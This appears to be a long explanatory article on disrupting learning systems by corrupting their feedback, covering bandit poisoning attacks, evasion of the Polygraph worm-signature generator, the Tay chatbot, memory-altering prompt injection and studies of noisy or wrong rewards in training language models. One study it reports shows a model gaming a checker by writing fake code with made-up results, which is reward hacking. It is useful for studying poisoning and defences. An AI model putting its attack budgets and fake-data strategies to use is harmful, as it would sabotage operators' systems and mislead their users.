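# Disrupting a learning system by corrupting its feedback: what works, what fails and when it is justified

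## How deployed systems learn from feedback, and what it means to disrupt them

Many computer systems keep learning after release. An online shop's recommendations adjust to what customers buy, a spam filter to what users report as junk, and a chatbot to what people type into it. Anyone who can supply that data can also supply bad data, and so make the system learn more slowly or learn the wrong thing. People do this to commit fraud, for fun, and in self-defence, as when artists alter the pictures they post so that image generators learn badly from them. Some activists want to use the same method against AI development as a whole.

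NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the field of adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It uses the term "poisoning" for corrupting the data a system will learn from so that the learned model comes out worse or different.

### One loop, step by step

A news site that ranks its stories by clicks learns through a feedback loop. It puts a story at the top of the page, logs which visitors click, and updates its estimate of how often readers click on that story. It then moves the story up or down based on the new estimate, and the cycle repeats. The operator is the company that runs the site and decides what it learns from. A channel is a route by which data reaches the learner, such as the click log. A disruptor is a person who deliberately corrupts the data that comes through a channel.

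A click serves here as a reward, a number that scores the learner's last action. Unlike a label, which gives the right answer for an example, such as the tag "junk" for an email, a reward does not show what the right action would have been. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Its simplest form is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds, plays one at a time, and sees a payout only from the machine just played. The gambler should put some coins in the machine that has paid best so far and some in the others, in case one of them is better. The news site has the same problem because it gets no clicks on stories it did not show.

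Suppose the site shows two stories 1,000 times each in the first hour. Story A gets 50 clicks (5%) and story B gets 30 (3%), so A should have the top spot. A disruptor who wants B there scripts 30 extra views of B, each ending in a click. B now has 60 clicks from 1,030 views, or 5.8%, and moves to the top. In the next hour, the site shows B to 10,000 real readers and 300 of them click. B's estimated click rate falls to 3.3%, and A returns to the top.

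Now suppose the disruptor adds 1,000 views of A with no clicks. A's rate drops to 50 in 2,000, or 2.5%, and B leads with its uncorrupted 3%. If the site always shows the current leader, it never shows A again, so it collects no new data on A and never corrects the error. A site that still gives A one visit in ten would collect 1,000 new views and 50 clicks in that next hour, which would bring A up to 3.3% and back ahead of B. Whether the loop corrects an error or locks it in depends on what the learner continues to observe.

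### Three speeds of learning

The news site learns continuously, and each click changes the ranking within minutes. A disruptor can therefore see quickly whether an attack is working, but genuine clicks start to dilute the attack's effect just as quickly.

Other systems learn in batches. The operator collects data for weeks or months and then trains a new version. Yao and Viswanath (2023) studied how easily users could inject toxic language into chatbots that the operator periodically trains on recent conversations. Language models that learn from crawled web pages are also trained in batches, and people have tried to plant bad pages for the crawlers to find. The delay gives the operator time to inspect the data, but bad data that slips through stays in the model until the next training run.

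The fastest adaptation happens within a single session and does not change the stored model. A user who mentions being vegetarian in the first message gets vegetarian recipes in the tenth, because the chatbot takes the whole conversation as input each time it answers. Bad input at this level normally disappears with the session, but it can persist if it alters the assistant's saved memory, a set of notes that the system reads back in later. In a case about hijacked desktop chat applications, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by a US non-profit, distinguishes malicious prompts that affect one chat thread from those that alter the saved memory and carry over into every new thread. Altering the memory does not change the underlying model.

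A frozen model, one that the operator has stopped training, therefore has no learning to disrupt. Typing nonsense into such a chatbot to "ruin its training" may spoil a conversation or waste computing time, but it does not change the model unless the operator uses the logs in a later training run, which may never happen.

### What counts as disruption

Disruption requires a channel that the disruptor can write to and that the system learns from. A thousand fake reviews disrupt nothing if no system learns from the page they are on. An outsider cannot corrupt the feedback of a model that trains only on its operator's private records. Several related practices resemble disruption, and each has a borderline case.

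Evasion means changing an input to fool a model during use, without changing what the model has learned. In NIST's classification, poisoning happens during training and evasion happens after deployment. A spammer who pads an advert with innocent words to get it past a filter is evading. But if the operator retrains the filter on the mail it let through and labels all of it as good, the same message also poisons the filter, because it becomes a training example that teaches the filter to accept similar mail.

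Jamming and overload are meant to stop a system from working at all, by drowning its inputs or exhausting its computers. NIST classes these as "availability breakdown", along with queries designed to consume energy and time. It puts some poisoning under the same heading, because a model that has learned from enough bad data is useless to everyone. As a borderline case, imagine a site that learns only from its latest 10,000 clicks, where a flood of meaningless clicks pushes out the real ones. This attack relies on volume, as jamming does, but it counts as disruption because the damage comes through what the site learns.

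Operators also add noise to data themselves. A statistics office may blur individual answers so that nobody can work out one person's reply from the published totals. The office chose the noise, knows its size and can allow for it, so this is not disruption. The matter is less clear when one party owns the data and another learns from it. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues, 2026) deals with eavesdroppers who record the signals of industrial machinery to learn how it behaves. It proposes altering the signals of a decoy installation so that the eavesdropper learns a wrong model, and contrasts this with an earlier scheme that adds random noise under a formal privacy guarantee. The earlier scheme's noise protects the owner's privacy, but it also corrupts the channel the eavesdropper learns from,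 so for the eavesdropper it meets the two conditions for disruption.

Hidden backdoors are hard to classify because they meet both conditions. An attacker adds training examples that contain a secret pattern, and the model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input. As NIST notes, the attacker has to control data both in training and in use. A backdoor differs in purpose from the disruption discussed here, since the attacker wants the learning to succeed everywhere else so that nobody notices. This distinction no longer holds if the trigger is a common word and the hidden behaviour is gibberish, because the model then breaks down for many ordinary users.

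### From radar to chatbots

Feeding an opponent's instruments false data is older than machine learning. In 1943 British bombers began dropping clouds of metallised strips, code-named Window and later known as chaff, cut to a length that reflected German radar signals. Radar operators could not pick out the aircraft from the cloud. Strictly, this was closer to jamming, because the radar did not learn from the signals it received. The Germans learned to work around the strips, however. Their engineers built add-on equipment to counter them, and their air force sent up fighters that hunted by searchlight. Modern radars can tell chaff from aircraft by the Doppler effect, the shift in a reflected signal's frequency caused by the target's speed.

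Researchers studying computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, used the same kind of attack on learning systems. A firewall can block a worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes that all its copies share. In 2005, a system called Polygraph generated signatures automatically by finding what the samples had in common in a pool of suspicious network traffic, such as everything that arrived at decoy machines. This worked even on worms that scramble themselves with each copy, because a few bytes must stay the same for the break-in to succeed. Some harmless traffic always gets into such a pool, but Polygraph's developers reported that the system could cope even when harmless traffic made up 80% of it.

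*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) examines a worm that supplies the noise itself. Each copy of the worm travels with a fake that looks like the same kind of web request and shares some random strings with that particular copy, but lacks the fixed bytes that break into the target.

Polygraph produced three kinds of signature: an unordered set of strings, an ordered list of strings, and a list of strings with scores. For the first two, it grouped samples by repeatedly merging the pair whose shared pattern would raise the fewest false alarms on normal traffic. Each copy of the worm shared strings with its own fake that were longer than the worm's fixed bytes, and so rarer in normal traffic. Polygraph therefore paired each copy with its fake instead of with another copy, and the resulting signature was useless against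 the next copy.

The scored list needed a different trick. Polygraph gave each string t the score

log [ P(t | suspicious traffic) / P(t | normal traffic) ]

and flagged any request whose scores added up to more than a threshold. Perdisci and colleagues took text that occurs in a modest share of normal requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1" at about 12%, cut it into overlapping fragments and scattered the fragments through the fakes. Each fragment then earned a score of its own. An innocent request from that browser contained all of them, collected all the points and outscored the worm. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of innocent traffic, and anything higher missed every worm.

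One fake per copy of the worm makes the pool 50% noise, well under the 80% Polygraph was supposed to survive. At that level, the worm defeated all three kinds of signature at once in 44% of 45 runs with one choice of text and 20% of 20 runs with another. Two fakes per copy raised those figures to 62% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues wrote that 50% noise could prevent useful signatures "a majority of the times", which overstates their results. They also rebuilt Polygraph from its published description because the software was not public. Still, the scored list failed in at least 90% of runs at a noise level it should have handled easily.

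The reason is that Polygraph's makers had planned for random noise, which is unrelated to what the system is learning. The worm's fakes were a directed perturbation, chosen to push the system towards a particular error. Perdisci and colleagues doubted that better calculations on the pooled data would solve this. A list of forbidden strings would not solve it either, since they had found around 300 strings an attacker could use in a sample of 5,000 requests. They favoured keeping the fakes out of the pool.

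The most famous case is much less clear. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American on Twitter and other services. Within hours it was posting praise of Hitler, and by the evening it was offline. Two days later Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

MITRE treats Tay as a textbook case of poisoning. In its account, Tay used conversations as training data, users coordinated to exploit "this feedback loop", and the bot then repeated their language unprompted to innocent people. But Tay also had a command, "repeat after me", which made it post whatever a user typed next. According to a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a search through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets showed that many of the nastiest were copies made on command, although some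 of the stranger ones came without prompting. Users of the message board 4chan had been baiting the bot for nearly six hours before one of them posted instructions for the command.

Tay's repeating text on request doesn't show that it learned, since a bot that never updates could do the same. Its unprompted tweets don't settle the question either, because a program that stitches sentences together from a large stock of text can produce something vile by accident. MIT Technology Review (2016) said that Tay was built to work users' text into its replies and tweets, and found it hard to call that process "learning". Users could certainly write to the channel, but it is doubtful that Tay learned from it in any lasting way, so Tay is weaker evidence for the power of poisoning than its fame suggests.

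### Four questions for any proposal

Whether corrupted feedback disrupts a system depends on which channel the disruptor writes to and whether the system learns from that channel. Tay shows how easily people assume that the system does learn from it.

A disruptor's influence depends partly on the share of the channel's data they control. Perdisci's worm could supply half the pool because it generated the traffic itself, while one reader among a news site's millions supplies only a tiny fraction of the data.

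Perturbations can be random or directed. Browser extensions that send decoy searches or click on every advertisement add something close to random noise, while the worm's fakes exploited the exact rule Polygraph used to group its samples. Directed perturbation usually does more damage for its size, but it requires knowing, or guessing well, how the learner works.

The operator can in principle respond by filtering the data, giving less weight to suspicious sources, closing the feedback channel or going back to an earlier model. Each response has drawbacks for the operator, and sometimes those drawbacks are most of what a disruptor achieves.

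## Random noise: why it slows learning more often than it stops it

The simplest way to corrupt feedback is to give it at random, by clicking on anything, rating by coin toss or filling in surveys without reading the questions. This requires no knowledge of how the learner works, but it achieves little against a learner with plenty of data.

### Counting clicks through noise

Suppose 12% of readers click on article A and 10% on article B, and the site has to work out from its log which is better. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that isn't there, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that is. By those standards, the number of views each article needs is

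n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two click rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 encode the 5% and the 80%. This comes to about 3,800 views per article.

Now suppose something flips 20% of the records at random, so that a click is logged as no click and vice versa. The log then counts 80% of A's real clicks and 20% of its non-clicks as clicks, so A's recorded rate is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 88% = 27.2%. B's is 26%. Both figures are badly wrong, but A is still ahead. The site now needs about 21,300 views per article to detect the difference.

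| Records flipped | Recorded click rates | Views needed per article | Time at a million visits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% and 10% | 3,800 | 11 minutes |
| 20% | 27.2% and 26% | 21,300 | 1 hour |
| 40% | 42.4% and 42% | 239,000 | half a day |
| 45% | 46.2% and 46% | 975,000 | 2 days |
| 49% | 49.24% and 49.2% | 24.5 million | 7 weeks |

Noise increases the number of views the site needs in two ways. First, a flip rate of f shrinks the gap between the articles by the factor (1 − 2f). At f = 40% the gap is five times smaller, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the site needs 25 times the views. Second, the records become more variable. A yes-or-no record with rate r has a variance of r(1 − r), which is largest at 50%, and flipping moves both rates towards 50%. At f = 40% this multiplies the views needed by another 2.5. Together the two effects account for the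 62-fold increase in the table.

More views overcome the noise because A's lead grows in proportion to the number of views, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. At a 40% flip rate, after 1,000 views each, A leads by 4 recorded clicks on average, while chance typically shifts the difference by about 22. After a million views each, A leads by 4,000 on average and chance typically shifts the difference by about 700.

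The averaging works only if the errors are independent of one another and equally likely for either article. Flipping 5% of B's records and none of A's would raise B's recorded rate to 14%, above A's 12%, and more data would then make the site more likely to pick B, the worse article. The table's figures are also for noise that can affect any record in the log. A group of users who click at random corrupts only its own records, so it does less damage than those figures.

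### The signal index J

The factor by which the gap shrinks applies well beyond click counting. Suppose a learner's outputs are good or bad, and feedback either rewards them or doesn't. The signal index J is the rate at which good outputs earn a reward minus the rate at which bad ones do. Statisticians call it Youden's index. If a false positive is a reward for a bad output and a false negative is a refusal of a good one, then

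J = 1 − (false-negative rate) − (false-positive rate)

J is 1 for perfect feedback, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for feedback that rewards bad outputs more often than good ones. Random flips at rate f produce both kinds of error at rate f, so J = 1 − 2f, which is 0.6 for 20% flips and 0.2 for 40%.

Much of the evidence on J comes from training language models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths or programming problem several times, a checking program scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Outsiders can rarely alter these scores, but this is still the best place to measure the effect of noise, because researchers can start with an accurate checker and add errors at a known rate.

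*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how J affects this kind of training. It treats each problem as a bandit problem whose options are the model's different ways of answering. The training method, GRPO, takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average score of its group of attempts, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. In the simplest version, every answer is either good or bad, and b is the model's current probability of giving a bad one.

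A good answer earns, on average, 1 minus the false-negative rate. A bad answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is J. Subtracting the group average leaves this difference alone, and dividing by σ turns it into J/σ. Training then lowers the log-odds of a bad answer, log[b/(1 − b)], at a speed proportional to b(1 − b) × J/σ, since it can compare good answers with bad ones only when the model produces both. Converting a change in log-odds into a change in b brings in b(1 − b) a second time. With η for the step size, the result is

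db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

Everything on the right side of the equation apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. Bad answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. If J is exactly 0, nothing pushes the model consistently either way, and it drifts.

On this account, noise that leaves J above 0 changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate, training needs roughly twice as many steps. (A later formula in their paper makes the speed of noisy learning proportional to 1/J, so that noise would speed learning up. It looks like a slip, because 1/J is the ratio of the times.)

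### What happened to a model that learned to program

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the result of each problem's test suite as correct and flipped it at set rates. The table gives the share of 594 unseen problems that the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

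| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The threshold at 0 is clear. The model still learned something from a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs, but training with one only slightly worse than a coin toss nearly destroyed its ability to program.

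At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the late stages of training, but that formula predicts that the run with false positives should have done better. The equation above fits the results better. With a starting accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts that the run with false negatives learns at about half the speed of clean training and the run with false positives at about a quarter. When most answers are bad, false positives add many undeserved rewards to the log, which increases σ. The equation is still only a rough guide, because it predicts about the same initial speed for the J = 0.7 run as for the better J = 0.3 run, and the J = 0.7 run finished well ahead.

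The experiment supports the claim about direction more firmly than the claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would have done.

The claim that noise only slows learning also fails under a common training setting. Operators often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting version. Learning then settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, so if noise weakens the rewards, the model improves less before it reaches that point. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove for their model of training that noise lowers the final accuracy under a fixed penalty, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty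 to their equation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random flips lowered the models' scores in El Mansouri's experiments by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, though part of that may come from an unusual training set-up.

### How much noise other models have survived

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the reward of every attempt for a randomly chosen 40% of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% of questions reversed, where J is 0, training collapsed. Gupta and Joshi note that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

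In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and drew new random scoring errors each time a problem came up. When the errors reversed the scores of a whole group of attempts, the model's average score stayed within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% and above it fell substantially. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the results support "good enough" more for these runs than for noisy checkers in general.

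They explain that reversing every score in a group exactly reverses the lesson the model takes from that group. If this happens with probability p, the average lesson is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the right one. This is the same factor that shrank the gap between the two articles.

Scattering the errors over individual attempts did more damage. At a 10% noise rate, scattered errors lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, whereas whole-group errors lowered it only to 0.891. Scattered errors distort the comparisons inside many groups, while whole-group errors leave nine groups in ten untouched. Lv and colleagues had reversed the feedback on whole questions because they thought scattered errors would hardly matter. Plesner and colleagues made only two runs with scattered errors on this model, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but two kinds of random noise with the same error rate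 can evidently do different amounts of damage.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claim that this kind of training tolerates bad data. They re-examined an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which a model improved a great deal even though every answer in its training key was supposedly wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had missed a right answer written in a different format. In a fuller check, they used a stronger model and manual inspection and removed 16.4% of the data.

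They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong answer keys. The model finished 9 points below clean training on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10 points below it on problems from American maths competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Random numbers in place of the keys were worse still, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level.

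The wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes, which made them easy to match. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and it explored less. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Human mistakes also did harm. In a set of 600 database questions, 62% of the human-written answers needed correction, and models trained on the original set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected set.

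Zhu and Kang also object to the random flips that Lv and colleagues used. Most real checkers are fixed programs that compare answers with a fixed key, so an error recurs every time the model returns to the question instead of appearing at random.

### Fresh noise and fixed errors

Gupta and Joshi resolve the dispute by distinguishing random flips, which do mild harm, from wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes, which are harmful. J may explain the difference, but the argument that follows is an inference from the published results, and none of these papers tests it directly.

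When the checker makes fresh random errors each time it grades, a question that misleads the model today will probably teach it correctly next time. At a 20% flip rate, J averages 0.6 on every question. If the answer key is wrong, however, repeating the question repeats the error instead of averaging it out. The right answer never earns a reward, and only the wrong answer in the key does, so J on that question is minus the chance that a bad answer matches the key. If the model never gives the matching answer, J is 0 and the question teaches nothing. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes this last point about labels in general.

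With every key wrong, J is 0 or negative everywhere, so the model should learn no maths. Consistent with this, Zhu and Kang's model gained only what a reward for layout would have given it, and when allowed several attempts per problem it solved fewer than before training. With half the keys wrong, average J should remain positive, because a wrong key rewards only one bad answer, whereas a flipped reward accepts all of them. Zhu and Kang found that half-wrong keys lowered scores by several points, while Lv and colleagues found that reversing half the rewards stopped learning altogether.

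Other results fit less well. With J negative everywhere, the model's accuracy should have fallen towards zero, but its first-attempt accuracy rose slightly. One likely reason is that even a wrong answer has to be in the right box to match the key, so the model still learned layout. The effect of random keys is harder to explain. The model would rarely have matched them, so J would have been barely below 0 and accuracy should have declined slowly. But random keys did more damage than the model's own mistakes, for which J was further below 0. Here J gives some indication of the direction of the change, but very little of its size.

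The argument also needs correcting in light of the experiment by Lv and colleagues, which covered 150 steps of 128 questions each, or about 19,200 questions from a pool of 57,000. The model would have seen hardly any question twice, so the checker had almost no chance to redraw its errors. J was −1 on 40% of the questions for the whole run, yet the model still learned. The errors must have averaged out across questions, because a habit of reasoning that helps with one problem helps with the next. Learning probably depends on J averaged over everything that trains the same skill. Fresh errors do less harm than fixed ones only when the learner returns to the same items, as it did in the study of 374 Python problems. A direct test would compare training for many passes on a fixed set of random flips with training on flips redrawn at each pass.

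If the inference is right, corrupting a stored item that the operator reuses, such as a label or an answer key, does more lasting harm than adding the same number of errors to a live stream. The harm may still be limited to that item unless enough related items share the error.

Even a correctly measured J applies only to the answers the learner was producing at the time, and those change as it learns. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with consistent ones on long sums with decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Its J started near 0, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. When a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy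 fell almost to nothing. A checker can cause this kind of collapse even if it accepts few wrong answers at the start, so the initial error rate predicts little once the learner can discover what triggers the error.

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and the models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters.

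### When noise helps the learner

A learner that always picks the current favourite can get stuck, like the news site that stopped showing its better story after a disruptor had spoiled the story's figures. An error that briefly lowers the favourite's ranking gives the neglected option another chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how researchers have deliberately used uninformative rewards to make learners explore in this way. Plesner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a learner searching for the lowest point on a mathematical surface full of hollows. The learner stayed near the hollow where it began, but adding noise sometimes let it escape towards the lowest one. They do not claim that noise helped their language models.

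Noise can also act as regularisation, which stops a learner from fitting its training data too closely. The evidence for this in language-model training is thin. El Mansouri and colleagues added noise to the rewards and then corrected for it mathematically. In some cases, including a small Llama model, this worked better than training without noise, and they suggest regularisation as the reason. Lv and colleagues found a higher peak score on two harder tests with 20% of rewards flipped than with none, but attributed this to the tests' variability.

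Rewards assigned by coin toss have a J of 0, so they contain no information about which answers are right. Yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other models gained little or got worse.

One explanation is that the model had memorised the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for a Llama model, so it had probably seen the test before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative training switches such a model towards retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this with new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards gave marginal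 and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated problems. They trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from just after its developers had begun training it on more selective material. Both versions learned from the same answers and the same coin tosses. The earlier version gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which version had written the answers, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7. In the best single run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but seldom uses, since chance sometimes reinforces the right habits.

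Because of the gap between the average and the best run, neither an operator trying to improve a model nor a disruptor trying to spoil one could rely on random rewards. Adding them to a model with dormant ability might occasionally improve it.

### When slowing is enough

Slowing a learner works as well as stopping it if the learner runs out of data or time first. With clean records, a local news site with 5,000 visits a day needs a day and a half to find the better of the same two articles. With 20% of the records flipped, it needs more than a week. With 40% flipped, it needs three months, and the answer is useless by then because readers have lost interest in both articles. The same noise delayed the large site by half a day.

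A large site can be in the same position if it spreads its visits thinly. If a million daily visits are divided evenly among 1,000 articles, each article gets 1,000 views a day. At a 40% flip rate, telling a 12% article from a 10% one would then take about eight months. Readers' interests also change. If the best article changes every day, a site that needs two days to identify it will always be promoting an outdated one.

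Training budgets impose a similar limit. Rad and colleagues' programming model gained 8 points with clean rewards, but only 1.8 or 3.2 points in the same number of steps at J = 0.3. More steps might have closed the gap, but they cost money, and an operator with a launch date or a fixed budget may release the weaker model.

The disruptor also has to keep working to maintain the delay. On a site with a million visits a day, keeping 40% of the records wrong means corrupting 400,000 every day. If the disruptor stops, genuine clicks soon dilute the corrupted records.

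## Directed perturbations: small changes that push the learner the wrong way

A small amount of corruption can mislead a learner if the errors all push it in the same direction, because such errors don't average out as random noise mostly does.

### Making the better option look worse

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers a disruptor who alters the rewards a bandit learner receives. In each round the learner picks an option, and the disruptor sees the choice and its reward, then changes the reward before passing it on. The disruptor wants the learner to pick an inferior option, the target, nearly every time. The corruption budget, C, is the total size of the changes across all rounds.

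The simplest attack subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner tries any option except the target. Suppose the learner chooses between two options over a million rounds. The better option's average reward is 0.2 higher than the target's, and each option's rewards have a variance of 1. If the disruptor subtracts 0.3 each time the learner tries the better option, its average reward appears 0.1 lower than the target's.

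The learner needs some time to reach this false conclusion, because it has to keep trying both options. A common rule, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. In one version the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has tried the option. Each try of the better option shrinks its bonus, until the bonus no longer makes up for the apparent gap of 0.1. The target's own bonus ends up close to zero, so this happens at about

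n = 2 ln T / (apparent gap)² = 2 × 13.8 / 0.01 ≈ 2,760

The learner therefore tries the better option only about 2,760 times in a million rounds. The disruptor's changes to the feedback total 2,760 × 0.3, or about 830. The learner loses 0.2 in each of the other 997,000 rounds, or about 199,000 in total. Jun and colleagues analyse a version of UCB with a larger bonus. That version would try the better option up to about 12,400 times, which would raise the disruptor's total to about 3,700 but hardly change the learner's loss.

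The total change the disruptor must make to the feedback grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds. Over a billion rounds, that total would be about 1,240, and the learner would lose about 200 million.

The same formula gives the result of other changes to the better option's reward over a million rounds:

| Change at each try | How the better option looks | Times tried | Total corruption | Learner's loss |
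|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 better | 999,300 | 0 | 140 |
| 0.3 up or down by coin toss | 0.2 better | 999,200 | 300,000 | 150 |
| 0.15 down | 0.05 better | 988,900 | 148,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.3 down | 0.1 worse | 2,760 | 830 | 199,000 |
| 0.5 down | 0.3 worse | 310 | 150 | 199,900 |
| 1.2 down | 1.0 worse | 28 | 33 | 200,000 |

The coin tosses change the feedback by the same amount each time as the successful attack, and by about 360 times as much in total, yet they do the learner almost no harm. Subtracting 0.15 pushes in the harmful direction but still fails, because the better option stays ahead. The learner keeps choosing it, so the disruptor has to change the feedback in nearly every round. Jun and colleagues prove that a fixed subtraction succeeds only if it exceeds the largest gap between the target and any other option. Above that threshold, a larger subtraction requires less total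 change, because the learner gives up on the other options sooner.

Raising the target's reward would also reverse the order of the two options, but the learner would then pick the target almost every round, and the disruptor would have to raise the reward each time. At 0.3 a round, the increases would total about 300,000.

A real disruptor would not know the gap in advance, so the attack that Jun and colleagues designed estimates it as the learner runs. Whenever the learner picks another option, the disruptor subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that option's average below the target's, with a margin to allow for chance. In one simulation of ten million rounds, a UCB learner under attack picked the target in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it picked the target 156 times.

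Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, found an attack that needs less total corruption, an amount that grows only with the square root of log T. It sharply lowers the reward of each rival option the first time the learner tries it, and lowers it further on every later try, so the learner rarely returns to it. Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less corruption.

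Misleading an ε-greedy learner takes more corruption than misleading a UCB learner. An ε-greedy learner usually picks the option with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. Over T rounds it therefore returns to every option about log T times, regardless of past results, and the disruptor has to corrupt those tries too. For this reason Zuo calls UCB "perhaps the most easily exploitable" of the common rules.

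### What the disruptor needs to know and be able to do

Zuo's attack depends on the arithmetic of UCB. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't require the disruptor to know the learner's rule. The disruptor keeps a record of the true rewards, estimates how far each option might be ahead of the target, and subtracts that much from the option's reward. This works against any learner whose losses would normally grow only with log T, because such a learner must give up quickly on options that look inferior. In simulations against UCB, the general attack had to change the rewards by a much larger total than the attack Jun and colleagues had tailored to that algorithm, though against ε-greedy the total was only slightly larger.

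Liu and Shroff also considered a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its recommendations at night. A disruptor with access to the stored clicks can look at the whole batch and calculate the smallest set of changes that puts the target on top. Here the disruptor does have to know the rule. In 1,000 simulated attempts with five options, the target was always the worst option and the attack always worked. The changes came to less than 10% of the size of the rewards against ε-greedy and less than 2% against UCB. (Both sizes are square roots of sums of squares, so a few large changes count for more than many small ones.)

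Most outsiders can't rewrite other people's clicks or submit an impermissible reward, such as a click worth minus 11. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a disruptor who can only add a limited number of fake records, each with a permissible reward, can still make a class of learners choose the target in nearly all rounds. The number of fake records grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

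*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter and more realistic case, in which the disruptor can add fake records only to the history with which the operator starts the system, and everything after launch is genuine. Against UCB, the disruptor still needs only about K log T fake records, where K is the number of options, if the target is reasonably good. If the target's rating is close to the lowest possible, the number needed rises to the order of T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3).

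The disruptor therefore has to praise the target as well as criticise its rivals. Ratings have a floor, so fake bad reviews can't push a rival below a target that is itself near the floor. The rival's score also keeps some bonus for uncertainty, and the target has to beat the total. The disruptor needs enough fake praise that genuine feedback doesn't dilute it too much before the end. Zeng and colleagues prove that every attack using close to the minimum number of fake records devotes a substantial share of them to praise, and in their own attack the share is about two-thirds. For two articles, a million rounds and a target that almost nobody clicks on, their formula gives about 59,000 fake records, of which some 40,000 are clicks on the target. The result also fits the behaviour of fraudulent sellers on Amazon, who have recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their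 purchases in return for five-star reviews.

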